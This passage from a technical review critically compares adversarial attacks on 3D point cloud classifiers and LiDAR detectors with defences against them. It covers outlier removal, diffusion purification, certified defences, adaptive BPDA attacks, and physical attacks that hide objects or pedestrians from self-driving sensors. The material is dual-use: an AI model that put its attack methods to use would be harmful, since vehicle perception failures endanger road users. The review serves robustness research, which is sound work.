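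The budget is a more likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues' budget is nominally twice as large as Dai and Xiao's, and they scale objects to a unit cube. If Dai and Xiao's objects fit a ball of radius 1, Zhao and colleagues allow four times as much movement relative to the object. In their PGD clouds, the furthest point averages 39% of the cube's width from the original, compared with about 7% of the object's width in Dai and Xiao's ShapeNet clouds.

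When the perturbation is large, an attack may succeed by distorting the shape rather than by exploiting a weakness that the networks share. Zhao and colleagues tested PGD with three surrogates and three targets, and all nine success rates were between 61% and 70%. FGSM's rates in the same table ranged from 30% to 76%. If PGD's success came from the surrogate's gradients, changing the surrogate should affect the rates more than it does. Testing random noise with the same Chamfer distance would settle the question. If the noise also succeeded 60% of the time, the PGD result would hardly count as a transfer attack.

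The implementation is also suspect. I-FGSM and PGD are nearly the same algorithm, and both use ε = 0.32 here. Yet the I-FGSM clouds made on PointNet have a Chamfer distance less than a quarter that of the PGD clouds, and they fool PointNet++ more often (78.0% of the time). Something besides ε must differ between the two attacks, perhaps the step size, the starting point or the projection. Other groups report much lower rates for simple gradient attacks. For FGSM from PointNet to PointNet++ on ModelNet40, *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack* reports 3.9%, while Zhao and colleagues report 68.2%.

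The budget, the scaling, the implementation and the mix of classes all differ between the two papers, so the published figures don't show how much each contributes to the remaining 47 points. Zhao and colleagues give no PGD rates by class, and neither paper runs PGD at a second budget with everything else fixed. Running one PGD implementation on all 40 classes at budgets of 0.16 and 0.32, with the same scaling and with results for each class, would separate most of these effects in an afternoon.

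## Testing attacks against defences

So far, the target has classified each adversarial cloud unaltered. A real system may clean the cloud first, or use a classifier trained to resist attacks. Attack papers report the success rate that remains against such a defence, while defence papers report how much accuracy the classifier recovers. If every error counts as a successful attack, including those the classifier would make anyway, an accuracy of 80% means a success rate of 20%.

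### Deleting points

Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes points at random. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it as keeping each point with probability 1/2, though many testers delete a fixed number instead, often 500. An attack that relies on a few precisely placed points loses some of them, while the object usually stays recognisable.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) chooses which points to delete. It computes each point's average distance to its k nearest neighbours, then the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation σ of these averages over the whole cloud:

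$$d_i=\frac1k\sum_{x_j\in N(x_i)}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_2,\qquad \text{keep } x_i \text{ if } d_i<\bar d+\alpha\sigma$$

On the flat surface from the section on visibility, 1,024 points lie 0.05 apart, and the attacker has lifted one of them by 0.5. The points' average distances to their neighbours have a mean of about 0.050 and a standard deviation σ of 0.014, so with α = 1.1 the threshold is 0.066. The lifted point's average distance is about 0.5, so SOR deletes it. If the attacker instead lifts every point by 0.01, the distances between neighbours stay the same and SOR does not detect the change.

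Spacing varies in real clouds, so SOR also deletes points that aren't adversarial. If points' average distances to their nearest neighbours followed a bell curve, α = 1.1 would remove about 14% of a clean cloud. Still, Zhou and colleagues checked 300 attacked clouds, and in most of them adversarial points made up a larger share of the points SOR deleted than of those SRS deleted at random.

### Rebuilding the surface

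DUP-Net runs SOR and then passes the remaining points through an upsampling network trained on clean shapes to add points evenly along a surface. A cloud of 1,024 points comes out with 2,048 or 4,096. On PointNet, DUP-Net eliminated 83.8% of attacks that moved points under an ℓ2 penalty and 50.0% of those that added points under a Hausdorff penalty, but only 9.0% of those that deleted 200 salient points. SOR deletes more points and the upsampler mostly fills in between the points it receives, and neither step is designed to replace a missing part.

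Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *IF-Defense*, go further and estimate the surface itself:

1. Run SOR.
2. Encode the remaining cloud as a latent code $z$. A decoder $f_\theta(z,x)$ then estimates the probability that any location $x$ is inside the object, and the surface is where this probability equals τ = 0.2.
3. Move the points for 200 iterations to minimise

$$\sum_i L_{ce}\big(f_\theta(z,x_i),\tau\big)-\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in N(x_i)}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\,e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/h^2}$$

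The first sum pulls points onto the estimated surface. The second is meant to spread them out, using h = 0.03 and five neighbours per point. As printed, it pushes apart only points closer than about 0.021 and weakly pulls together those further apart.

Sampling new points from the estimated surface would be simpler, but the surface tends to lose thin parts. In one example it lost a chair's legs, and PointNet labelled the resampled chair a monitor. When the defence moves the existing points instead, the points in the missing legs stay where they are, because the estimated probability hardly changes around them and so gives them no direction to move in.

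IF-Defense repairs scattered points much better than deformed shapes. On ModelNet40, it raised PointNet's accuracy on clouds perturbed by the KNN attack from 8.5% to 87.0%, compared with 76.6% for SOR. On the deformed shapes that LG-GAN generates, accuracy with IF-Defense was about 50% for PointNet and about 20% for PointNet++.

### Retraining the classifier

Adversarial training adds adversarial clouds, with their correct labels, to the training set. It works best against the attacks used in training. In Wu and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained PointNet correctly classified 25.4% of Xiang and colleagues' moved-point clouds and 5.0% of LG-GAN's. With plain SOR and no retraining, the figures were 82.8% and 34.9%.

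Hybrid training, which Dai and Xiao take from a 2023 benchmark by Ji and colleagues, mixes several kinds of adversarial cloud into the training set so that the classifier learns to resist more than one kind.

### Certified defences

The defences above have only been shown to work against particular attacks, whereas a certified defence is proven to work against every attack within a stated limit.

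*PointGuard* (2021) classifies many small random subsets of a point cloud and outputs the label with the most votes. Suppose each subset has 16 of 1,024 points, and an attacker changes 10 points. About 85% of subsets contain none of the changed points, so at most 15% of the votes can change. If the true class has 70% of the votes and its closest rival has 20%, the true class still wins by 55% to 35% even if all 15% move to the rival. If the attacker changes 20 points, 27% of the votes could move, which is enough to reverse the result, so the correct label is no longer guaranteed.

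The certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, so even a misclassified cloud can have a valid certificate. *PointGuard* therefore counts a cloud only if its label is also correct.

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate and certifies that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same for any perturbation within an ℓ2 distance δ. If each changed point can move up to λ, the guarantee covers $\lfloor\delta^2/\lambda^2\rfloor$ changed points. In a ball of radius 1, a point can move up to 2, so certifying even one arbitrary change requires δ = 2. But smoothing can cover an attack that moves every point slightly, while a guarantee that only limits the number of changed points cannot.

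PointGuard estimates its votes from a finite number of random subsets, so its guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. *PointCert* (2023) claims the first deterministic guarantee against attacks that add, delete, modify or perturb points.

Certificates that cover a few changed points offer little protection against shape completion attacks. 3DAdvDiff generates 1,848 of its 2,048 points, far more than such a certificate allows. There is also no original cloud to certify.

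### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model can also serve as a defence. The defender adds enough noise to the suspect cloud to drown out the attacker's changes, runs the reverse process to remove the noise, and classifies the result. If the attacker has changed the clean cloud $x_0$ by δ, then after λ steps the forward process gives

$$x_\lambda=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\lambda}\,x_0+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\lambda}\,\delta+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\lambda}\,\eta$$

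Too few noising steps leave the perturbation δ in the point cloud, while too many also destroy details such as chair legs, which the diffusion model then has to generate from scratch.

In *Ada3Diff*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) choose the number of diffusion steps separately for each cloud. They fit a plane to each point's neighbourhood of 10 points, measure the point's distance from that plane, and average these distances over the cloud. They use the same measurement on clean clouds to set four ranges of distortion. A cloud in the lowest range gets a quarter of the maximum of 20 steps, and one in the highest range gets all 20. The program repeats the full sequence of measuring the cloud, adding noise and removing it until it has run four times.

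If the ranges are true quartiles, a quarter of clean clouds also get the maximum. By this measure, an object with many sharp edges or thin double surfaces looks distorted even without an attack.

The following accuracies are for CurveNet on ModelNet40. The "fixed" row uses the same diffusion model but always adds 20 steps of noise.

| Defence | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AdvPC (%) | AOF (%) | 200 points deleted (%) |
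|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| SRS | 86.8 | 74.8 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 57.7 |
| SOR | 91.0 | 64.0 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 78.8 |
| DUP-Net | 88.8 | 79.5 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 74.2 |
| IF-Defense | 86.7 | 83.7 | 62.3 | 47.3 | 77.6 |
| Diffusion, fixed | 86.4 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 83.6 | 75.4 |
| Ada3Diff | 88.4 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 78.1 |

Diffusion helps most against AdvPC and AOF, which distort the cloud more than PGD does. It barely helps when points are missing, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that restoring them would need more noise and extra guidance for the denoising.

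Adapting the noise level accounts for little of this. It raises accuracy by 2 points on clean clouds and 1.8 on AOF compared with a fixed 20 steps. But a fixed 10 steps does slightly better than Ada3Diff's 20-step version on clean clouds (89.1%) and on all five attacks in that comparison (85.6% on AOF, for example). The reason for allowing 20 steps is that more noise should help against an attacker who knows about the defence.

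### Filtering in a spectral domain

PWAVEP, the 2026 defence by Li and colleagues, needs no training. Like 3DHacker, it links each point to its nearest neighbours (here 20) and splits the shape into low and high frequencies. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will put most of the change into high frequencies. They use wavelets, which describe the frequencies around each point, because a plain frequency filter would act on the whole object.

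PWAVEP gives each point a score that combines how strongly its high-frequency wavelet coefficients affect the classifier's loss with how unusual its spacing is. It deletes the 1% of points with the highest scores. For the next 9%, it sets the most influential high-frequency coefficient to zero and rebuilds the coordinates.

Across four classifiers and five attacks, accuracy after PWAVEP ranged from 66.5% to 89.8% on ModelNet40 and from 72.9% to 98.7% on ShapeNet. HiT-ADV, which hides broad deformations in complex regions, was the hardest attack for three of the four classifiers on ModelNet40 and for all four on ShapeNet. These are the PointNet results on ModelNet40:

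| Defence | GeoA3 (%) | SI-Adv (%) | HiT-ADV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOR | 62.3 | 63.1 | 59.6 |
| Ada3Diff | 64.3 | 51.1 | 63.2 |
| PWAVEP | 80.2 | 75.5 | 66.5 |

Ada3Diff does far worse here than in its own paper. Li and colleagues attribute this to its distortion estimate, which is plausible for SI-Adv. That attack slides points along the surface, so they stay close to the local plane, the estimate is low, and the defence adds little noise. Li and colleagues also found no official code and re-implemented Ada3Diff themselves, so part of the drop may come from their version.

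With the PWAVEP defence, PointNet reaches 91.1% accuracy on ModelNet40 against attacks that add points, which is higher than the 89.2% it originally scored on clean shapes. The test set is therefore probably easier than the full benchmark, and it may leave out shapes that PointNet gets wrong even without an attack.

PWAVEP also needs the classifier's gradients. When the defender has to estimate them from outputs, accuracy falls by about 5 points on average and by up to 19 on PointNet++.

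### The cost on clean shapes

Most inputs to a classifier are not attacks, so even a small loss of accuracy on clean shapes matters. The next table gives this loss on ModelNet40 in percentage points. The Ada3Diff figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues tested IF-Defense with two surface networks, and the table uses the same one throughout.

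| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRS | 1.0 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| SOR | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| DUP-Net | 0.7 | 3.6 | 38.0 | 9.8 |
| IF-Defense | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Adversarial training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Ada3Diff | 2.1 | not given | 5.1 | 5.1 |

PWAVEP lowers clean accuracy by about 1 point. The comparison in *PointGuard* hints at the loss from certified defences. *PointGuard* sets the noise for randomised smoothing to a standard deviation of 0.5 so that the two methods have similar clean accuracy. When an object is scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, that much noise hides most of its detail.

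DUP-Net cuts DGCNN's accuracy from 91.5% to 53.5%. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 92.3% to 64.0%. The cause is probably the points DUP-Net adds. DGCNN describes each point by a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and in a cloud with two to four times as many points, those neighbours cover a much smaller patch of surface. PointNet supports this explanation, since it ignores neighbours and loses almost no accuracy.

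The two papers also report different losses for IF-Defense on DGCNN, 3.2 and 8.1 points. Anyone deploying a defence should measure this loss on their own classifier.

### 3DAdvDiff under defences

Dai and Xiao made adversarial clouds, passed them through five defences and counted the remaining errors. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent on ShapeNet, then on ModelNet40.

| Attack | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net | IF-Defense | Hybrid training |
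|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.9 / 61.3 | 1.0 / 17.6 | 0.7 / 16.5 | 13.8 / 14.3 | 1.9 / 0.4 |
| KNN | 4.0 / 94.5 | 0.9 / 85.4 | 0.4 / 48.9 | 13.0 / 22.4 | 1.3 / 12.1 |
| SI-Adv | 10.8 / 75.1 | 0.9 / 22.1 | 0.9 / 20.3 | 14.9 / 18.6 | 2.0 / 19.1 |
| PF-Attack | 8.5 / 47.5 | 3.6 / 77.3 | 2.8 / 43.0 | 13.9 / 29.2 | 2.0 / 13.6 |
| 3DAdvDiff, basic | 82.2 / 95.6 | 9.9 / 90.5 | 9.6 / 88.3 | 30.0 / 52.1 | 9.4 / 31.5 |
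| 3DAdvDiff, full | 85.9 / 98.7 | 49.1 / 96.0 | 36.9 / 95.4 | 22.5 / 43.7 | 96.1 / 98.6 |

On ShapeNet, the older attacks almost never succeed against any defence. They remain far more effective against defences on ModelNet40, so whether simple filters stop perturbation attacks depends on the dataset. Transferred attacks also had little success on the same three ShapeNet classes.

Dai and Xiao's ModelNet40 figure for the KNN attack, 85.4% success on PointNet after statistical outlier removal (SOR), looks too high. After SOR, Wu and colleagues found errors on 23% of KNN clouds, and Zhang and colleagues on 20%. Both of these results cover all 40 classes and include clouds that were misclassified even without an attack. Different attack settings are the most likely reason for the gap.

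On ShapeNet, IF-Defense may itself cause the classifier to mislabel about 13% of shapes. The older attacks in the table all succeed between 13.0% and 14.9% of the time under it, whatever their method. PGD's higher success rate under IF-Defense (13.8%, compared with 1.0% under SOR) may therefore not mean that IF-Defense is worse at stopping attacks. If the defence does cause these errors, the full attack accounts for only 9 or 10 points of its 22.5% success rate. Testing clean shapes under each defence would settle this, but Dai and Xiao don't report such a test.

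### Why smooth shapes pass the filter

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points based only on their distance from their neighbours. If a diffusion model gives a chair an odd armrest whose points are spaced like those in the rest of the chair, there are no outliers to delete.

Diffusion alone doesn't guarantee such a shape. The basic version of 3DAdvDiff still succeeds 82.2% of the time on ShapeNet when SRS deletes points at random, but only 9.9% of the time when SOR deletes the most isolated ones. Much of its effect must come from loosely placed points, which the final guided steps may have left behind. The full version raises the success rate under SOR to 49.1%. Dai and Xiao attribute this to restricting changes to 200 salient points per step, but the full version also adds resampling and two more surrogates, and no experiment tests these changes separately under a defence.

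They attribute the attack's success under random deletion (SRS) to resampling, which trains the attack to work on random halves of the cloud. This explanation is also incomplete, because the basic version has no resampling and is only 4 points behind.

IF-Defense removes more of the effect because its network compresses the whole cloud into a code and rebuilds the kind of surface it learned from clean objects, so it can remove changes that leave no point isolated. A slight ripple or an unusual arrangement of points on the surface is unlikely to survive that compression, however smooth it is. A change large enough to survive would be closer to a real change of shape, so the original label might no longer apply. Against this defence, the full attack does worse than the basic one on both datasets, and Dai and Xiao attribute this to the restriction to salient points. Small local changes are presumably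 the easiest to smooth away.

The jump under hybrid training, from 9.4% to 96.1% on ShapeNet, has no such explanation, and Dai and Xiao don't discuss it. Someone should repeat the test before anyone concludes that the full attack defeats hybrid training.

### The filtering results of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues tested two defences: simple random sampling (SRS) with 500 of 2,048 points deleted, and statistical outlier removal (SOR) with k = 2 and α = 1.1. The DPMA attack stretches a flat parameter plane.

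| Attack | PointNet: none / SRS / SOR (%) | DGCNN: none / SRS / SOR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues (ℓ2) | 100.0 / 53.0 / 13.8 | 100.0 / 31.1 / 2.3 |
| GeoA3 | 100.0 / 81.7 / 42.8 | 100.0 / 77.7 / 56.3 |
| LG-GAN | 99.2 / 92.1 / 67.3 | 86.1 / 80.6 / 50.2 |
| DPMA | 93.8 / 93.5 / 87.0 | 97.5 / 94.7 / 93.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 94.2 / 90.4 / 93.1 | 95.2 / 92.4 / 94.6 |

Neither filter has much effect on their attack, or on DPMA on DGCNN. DPMA uses no diffusion model, so the advantage seems to belong to attacks that deform the surface smoothly, by any method. In the separate comparison with transfer attacks, SOR lowered the success rate from 86–87% to 85–86%, and SRS lowered it to 81–85%.

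These filters are weak tests. With k = 2, a clump of three stray points stays in the cloud because each point has two close neighbours. SRS leaves three quarters of the points in place. Zhao and colleagues didn't test any defence that rebuilds the shape, such as DUP-Net or IF-Defense, and those defences weaken 3DAdvDiff most.

SOR itself also seems to cause errors in this set-up. PGD clouds made on PointNet fooled CurveNet 67.6% of the time without a defence and 82% of the time with SOR. The filter is probably damaging the objects, but without clean shapes as a control, there is no way to tell how much of the 85–86% comes from that damage.

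### Attackers who know about the defence

In nearly all of these tests, the attacker prepared the point cloud for an undefended classifier, without knowing about the defence. Some papers call this white-box because the attacker knows the classifier completely. Zhang and colleagues use the more accurate term "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence that processes its input.

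In an adaptive attack, the attacker treats the defence and the classifier as one network and follows the gradient through both. Testing a defence only on attacks that don't take it into account can overstate its robustness, because the defence may have changed which perturbations fool the classifier without making it harder to fool.

DUP-Net is the clearest case of a defence failing against an attack adapted to it. Its SOR step has no gradient because it either keeps a point or deletes it, and Zhou and colleagues listed this as an advantage. But the upsampling network has a gradient, and *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) joined that network to the classifier. Carlini-Wagner attacks on the combination then succeeded against DUP-Net 100% of the time. Even simple PGD worked, because the upsampler was sensitive to small changes in the coordinates.

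When a defence includes a step without a usable gradient, an attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the cloud, computes the classifier's gradient at the output, and applies that gradient to the original cloud as if the defence had changed nothing. This works tolerably well when the defence's output is close to its input.

Zhang and colleagues ran such an attack on Ada3Diff for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 72.8%, from 87.6% against ordinary PGD. In the same table, accuracy was 32.0% with IF-Defense, 22.6% with DUP-Net, 15.5% with SOR and 12.6% with SRS. The caption describes the attack as white-box "for Ada3Diff", so the other four defences may have been tested on point clouds designed to beat Ada3Diff. If so, their accuracies don't measure how well each defence works against an attack designed for it.

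The 72.8% is an upper limit on Ada3Diff's real robustness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BPDA gives only an approximate gradient and is not the best possible adaptive attack. Ada3Diff also adds new random noise on each run, so the gradient from a single run is noisy. An attacker could average the gradient over several runs, much as 3DAdvDiff averages over half-samples.

That averaging makes the full 3DAdvDiff partly adaptive to SRS, since its half-samples use the same rule that defines SRS. The other 3DAdvDiff results, the results of Zhao and colleagues, the tables by Wu and colleagues and the numbers for PWAVEP all come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Certificates, by contrast, hold for any attacker who stays within the limit, including one who knows exactly how the defence works.

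So the 22.5% under IF-Defense is no reason to trust that defence against a diffusion attack. An attacker could put IF-Defense in front of the surrogates during the guided steps. Doing this exactly would be slow, because the 200 guided steps use 1,000 half-samples and each would need 200 iterations of surface fitting. With BPDA, the attacker wouldn't have to differentiate through those iterations but would still have to run them. Fewer guided steps or a faster surface network might make the attack practical.

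Apparently, neither diffusion attack has been tested against a diffusion defence. Ada3Diff would add at most 20 steps of noise to a 3DAdvDiff shape at a time, then denoise it without guidance. If its noise schedule resembles PVD's, those 20 steps cover only a small part of the 200 that the attacker steered. The added noise might still blur the adversarial changes, but the finished shape is already plausible under a similar diffusion model, so denoising is less likely to undo them.

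## From single shapes to the sensors of vehicles and robots

In every attack described so far, the attacker passes a list of coordinates directly to a classifier. An attacker outside a vehicle normally can't do this. They can change an object in the street, but a sensor then measures it, and software has to find it among the road, buildings and traffic before labeling it. Zhao and colleagues' claim about an autopilot leaves out all of these steps.

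### What the sensor measures

A LiDAR sensor sends out its beams in fixed directions. If $r_i$ is the direction of beam $i$, written as a vector of length 1, the resulting point is

$$x_i=t_i\,r_i$$

where $t_i$ is the distance to the nearest surface in that direction. The attacks in earlier sections could change three coordinates per point. With fixed beams, an object in the scene can only change $t_i$. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* that the points can't be treated independently, because reshaping a surface to move one of them may move others too.

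Scans also become sparser with distance. Cao and colleagues took their beam directions from a Velodyne HDL-64E, a common research sensor, and counted about 2,000 horizontal angles and 60 vertical ones. If the horizontal angles cover a full circle, neighbouring beams are 3 centimetres apart at a distance of 10 metres and 16 centimetres apart at 50 metres. With a vertical spacing of 0.4 degrees, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high would return about 1,200 points at 10 metres but fewer than 50 at 50 metres. By contrast, a ModelNet40 classifier usually receives 1,024 points per object, taken from all sides.

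A diffusion model can fill in a sparse scan, but Zhang and Laganière (2026) warn in *Physics-Aware Diffusion for LiDAR Point Cloud Densification* that such models are slow and can produce "ghost points". Filling in the scan of a distant car to make it look more like a benchmark shape could therefore introduce errors even without an attacker.

Each object hides its own far side and blocks the sensor's beams from reaching whatever is behind it. An attacker who inserts points into a recorded scan without removing the background points behind them produces a scan that no ordinary sensor would return.

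### Finding an object before naming it

Vehicles use detectors, which take a whole scene and return a list of boxes. In *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a survey, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022) write each box as

$$B=[x_c,\,y_c,\,z_c,\,l,\,w,\,h,\,\theta,\,\text{class}]$$

The first three numbers give the centre of the box, the next three its length, width and height, and θ its heading. Unlike a classifier, which always returns a label, a detector can return nothing. For a vehicle, missing a pedestrian is usually worse than mistaking one for a cyclist.

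The LiDAR software in Baidu's Apollo 2.0 driving platform processes data both before and after its neural network. According to Cao and colleagues, it first uses a map to discard irrelevant points. It then sorts the rest into vertical columns and computes eight numbers for each column, such as the number of points and their greatest height. The network scores the columns, and later steps group them into objects, fit boxes around them and track them from one scan to the next. A group needs more than three points to count as an object.

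If an attacker moves a point sideways within its column, the eight numbers from the first step stay the same, and so does the network's output.

An attack's success rate against a detector also depends on how closely researchers require the predicted box to match the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the two boxes divided by the total space they cover. Suppose a detector finds a car 4 metres long and draws a box of the right size, but places it 0.8 metres too far forward. The boxes share 3.2 metres of a combined 4.8, so the IoU is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, that counts as a missed car, although the vehicle's software still registers an object there.

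### Why a new scan can undo an attack

An attack that relies on a few stray points is the least likely to work against a real sensor. The attacker would have to build a small protrusion where each point was and hope that a beam hits it. At 10 metres, the beam spacing above gives about one beam per 22 square centimetres. If we treat the beams as thin lines, a protrusion with a frontal area of 1 square centimetre would appear in only about one scan in 22.

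Attacks such as SI-Adv slide points along a surface and barely change its shape, so they leave an attacker even less to build as a physical object. Sampling the surface again also tends to undo these attacks, and the lidar on a moving car does this constantly because its beams land in slightly different places in each scan.

A smooth shape from a diffusion model should do better, since someone could in principle turn it into a surface and print it. But viewpoint is especially a problem for Dai and Xiao's attack. A scanner placed where the camera was when it captured the fixed fragment would record only the visible side and miss any adversarial changes at the back. Dai and Xiao fool their surrogates with all 2,048 points, so the attack could succeed much less often when the scanner sees only one side.

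Attackers can get around some of these limits by spoofing the sensor, using lasers to add false points or remove real ones, but this requires special equipment. Alternatively, they can optimise the surface of an object instead of its points, using simulated scans from many positions. Most of the physical studies take this second approach.

### Printed objects and rooftop cargo

Cao and colleagues' attack, LiDAR-Adv, starts from a cube and reshapes it until Apollo's LiDAR module no longer detects it. In simulation, with full access to the network, the attack hid a 50-centimetre object in 32 of 45 positions and a 75-centimetre one in 23 of 45. The larger object is probably harder to hide because more beams hit it. Without access to the network's parameters, a trial-and-error search hid the smaller object in 28 positions and the larger one in 16.

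The physical test used an object printed at full size and placed on a road. A car with a LiDAR sensor drove past it, and Apollo's LiDAR module then processed the recordings. The module missed the object in all 36 frames but detected an ordinary box of the same size in 12 of 18.

The difference is large, but consecutive frames from one drive are not independent tests. If each result comes from a single pass, the experiment tested each object only once. The car also travelled at different speeds in the two tests, and the module missed the plain box a third of the time. Still, the result is evidence that a shape optimised in simulation can affect measurements from a physical sensor.

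LiDAR-Adv can also try to make the system give a chosen wrong label, which is closer to the attacks on classifiers. This succeeded in 75% of attempts in simulation. The physical test covered only hiding an object from the system.

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed one object that hides any car carrying it on its roof. They tested it only in simulation, calculating where LiDAR beams would hit the object and inserting it into recorded street scans from KITTI, a driving dataset.

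The headline success rate of 80% applies only to PIXOR, a detector that works on a view from above. Attacks succeeded 77.3% of the time on the standard version and 80.9% on a variant. Attacks designed for two other detectors succeeded 57.5% of the time on PointPillar and 32.3% on PointRCNN. Against PointRCNN, the success rate was close to zero for cars near the sensor, which return the most points and are the ones a vehicle most needs to detect.

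All of these rates use an IoU threshold of 0.7, so they may include cars that the detector found but placed badly. Tu and colleagues also plot results for other thresholds, which is the right way to check for this.

Attacks transferred between these detectors as unevenly as they do between classifiers. The object designed for PointPillar hid cars from PIXOR 54.9% of the time, but the object designed for PIXOR hid them from PointPillar only 8.2% of the time.

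The most useful control was a set of household and sports objects. An unaltered couch on the roof hid 23.3% of the cars that PIXOR had detected without it, and an unaltered canoe hid 26.9%, so part of the problem is that roof cargo is rare in the training data. After the attack deformed these objects by at most 3 centimetres, the rates rose to 68.6% and 59.5%.

A PointNet classifier trained on ShapeNet still labeled the altered couch correctly 93.8% of the time. The deformation that made the detector miss the car hardly affected the classifier, so testing either the detector or the classifier gives poor evidence about the other.

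Retraining PIXOR with random objects on car roofs cut the attack's success rate from 77.3% to 14.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary scans. Tu and colleagues tested the retrained detector adaptively, by designing a new object against it, a step missing from most papers on classifiers. This is an encouraging result for such a simple defence, although the new object still hid about one car in seven from the detector.

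### Mist and smoke

*A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines water mist and smoke, which have no fixed shape. The researchers scanned a real car behind them with a 32-beam LiDAR sensor. In one series, the car returned 757 points in clear air and between 274 and 325 through the mist.

The team simulated the attack. They trained a generative adversarial network to imitate the recorded mist and smoke, then added its output to scans from KITTI and nuScenes, another driving dataset. For each beam, they kept only the nearest point, so the mist blocked parts of the car behind it as it would in a real scan. They tested twelve detector configurations, six on each dataset. Mist hid between 83% and 95% of the cars that the detectors had found in clean scans, and smoke hid between 76% and 93%.

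The mist doesn't target a weakness of a particular network, although the team chose its position and density to raise the success rate. If mist removes most of a car's points, a person looking at the remaining ones might miss the car as well. This is another case of the label preservation problem, so the result is better evidence about sensing in bad conditions than about adversarial shapes. Running the same detectors on the recorded scans of the real car would be a more direct test than adding artificial mist to other people's data.

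### Pedestrians designed by text

*OBJVANISH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-to-3D model, which turns a written description into a 3D object. The attack searches for a description of a person with everyday objects that produces a 3D object a LiDAR detector will miss. It restricts the search to combinations of 13 real objects that the team had already modelled in 3D, so that the result can be staged in the real world.

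Li and colleagues first attacked six detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator, after fine-tuning the detectors on their own data. They then moved to a test field, where one of five participants carried the chosen objects towards a stationary car with a 128-beam sensor. The table gives detection rates from one of three simulated scenes and success rates for the physical attack.

| Detector | Simulated: ordinary pedestrian detected | Simulated: pedestrian with objects detected | Physical: attack success |
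|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 89.6% | 37.6% | 84.6% |
| IA-SSD | 83.6% | 31.7% | 90.3% |
| SAFDNet | 91.0% | 36.1% | 86.7% |
| VoxelNeXt | 83.1% | 26.2% | 90.6% |
| HEDNet | 87.0% | 30.1% | 85.3% |
| PDV | 81.3% | 21.1% | 81.6% |

The attack succeeds only if the detector returns no box for the person or one with an IoU below 0.1, so slightly misplacing the box isn't enough.

In the simulation, the detectors missed between 9% and 19% of ordinary pedestrians. The table of physical results has no corresponding figure for people without objects, so it is unclear how many of the misses in the physical test were caused by the objects.

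Descriptions chosen at random succeeded 71.0% of the time on average across the six detectors, compared with 87.7% for optimised ones. Most of the effect therefore comes from simply carrying bulky objects, which people do every day without meaning to deceive anyone. Tu and colleagues' result with a plain couch supports the same conclusion, though less strongly.

The paper also reports results for 32 and 64 beams under its physical settings, where the attack works better. The only real sensor it describes has 128 beams, and it doesn't explain how the team obtained the other results.

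Physical studies are hard to compare because each uses its own sensor, site and objects. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, blame inconsistent set-ups and hardware differences for the field's poor reproducibility. They offer open-source code and a common test procedure that doesn't depend on a particular device, and report that attacks made in simulation transferred to a physical LiDAR system.

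### A diffusion attack on range images

*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) presents the diffusion attack closest to LiDAR data. A range image is a grid with one pixel for each beam direction, and each pixel stores a distance. The format suits the problem because a model that generates range images can't put two points on one beam or move a point sideways off its beam.

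The targets are segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. Bouras and colleagues start with a public diffusion model that generates a street scene from a map of labels. It works on a compressed version $z$ of the image and takes 50 denoising steps. During the second half of the run, each step adds a push:

$$z_{t-1}=z_{t-1}^{\text{ddim}}+s\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}$$

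The first term is the ordinary denoising step. The gradient $g_t$ points in the direction that most increases the surrogate's average error over the labelled pixels. Dividing it by its length gives every push the same size, $s$. In 3DAdvDiff, by contrast, the push grows with the gradient and shrinks with the noise level.

The sampler adds no new noise as it runs, so rerunning it from the same starting noise and label map without the adversarial guidance shows exactly what it would have generated without the attack. This unguided sample serves as a control, which Dai and Xiao's success rates lack.

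Bouras and colleagues generated 1,024 scenes for each setting, using label maps from SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point. CENet was the surrogate and RangeNet++ was the unseen target. They measured accuracy by mean IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true pixels of each class, averaged over the classes. The accuracy drops below are relative to the unguided twins. The Fréchet range image distance (FRID) compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real scans, and a lower value means the images are more realistic.

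| Attack | Drop on CENet | Drop on RangeNet++ | Chamfer distance | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guided, s = 3 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 0.52 | 98.6 |
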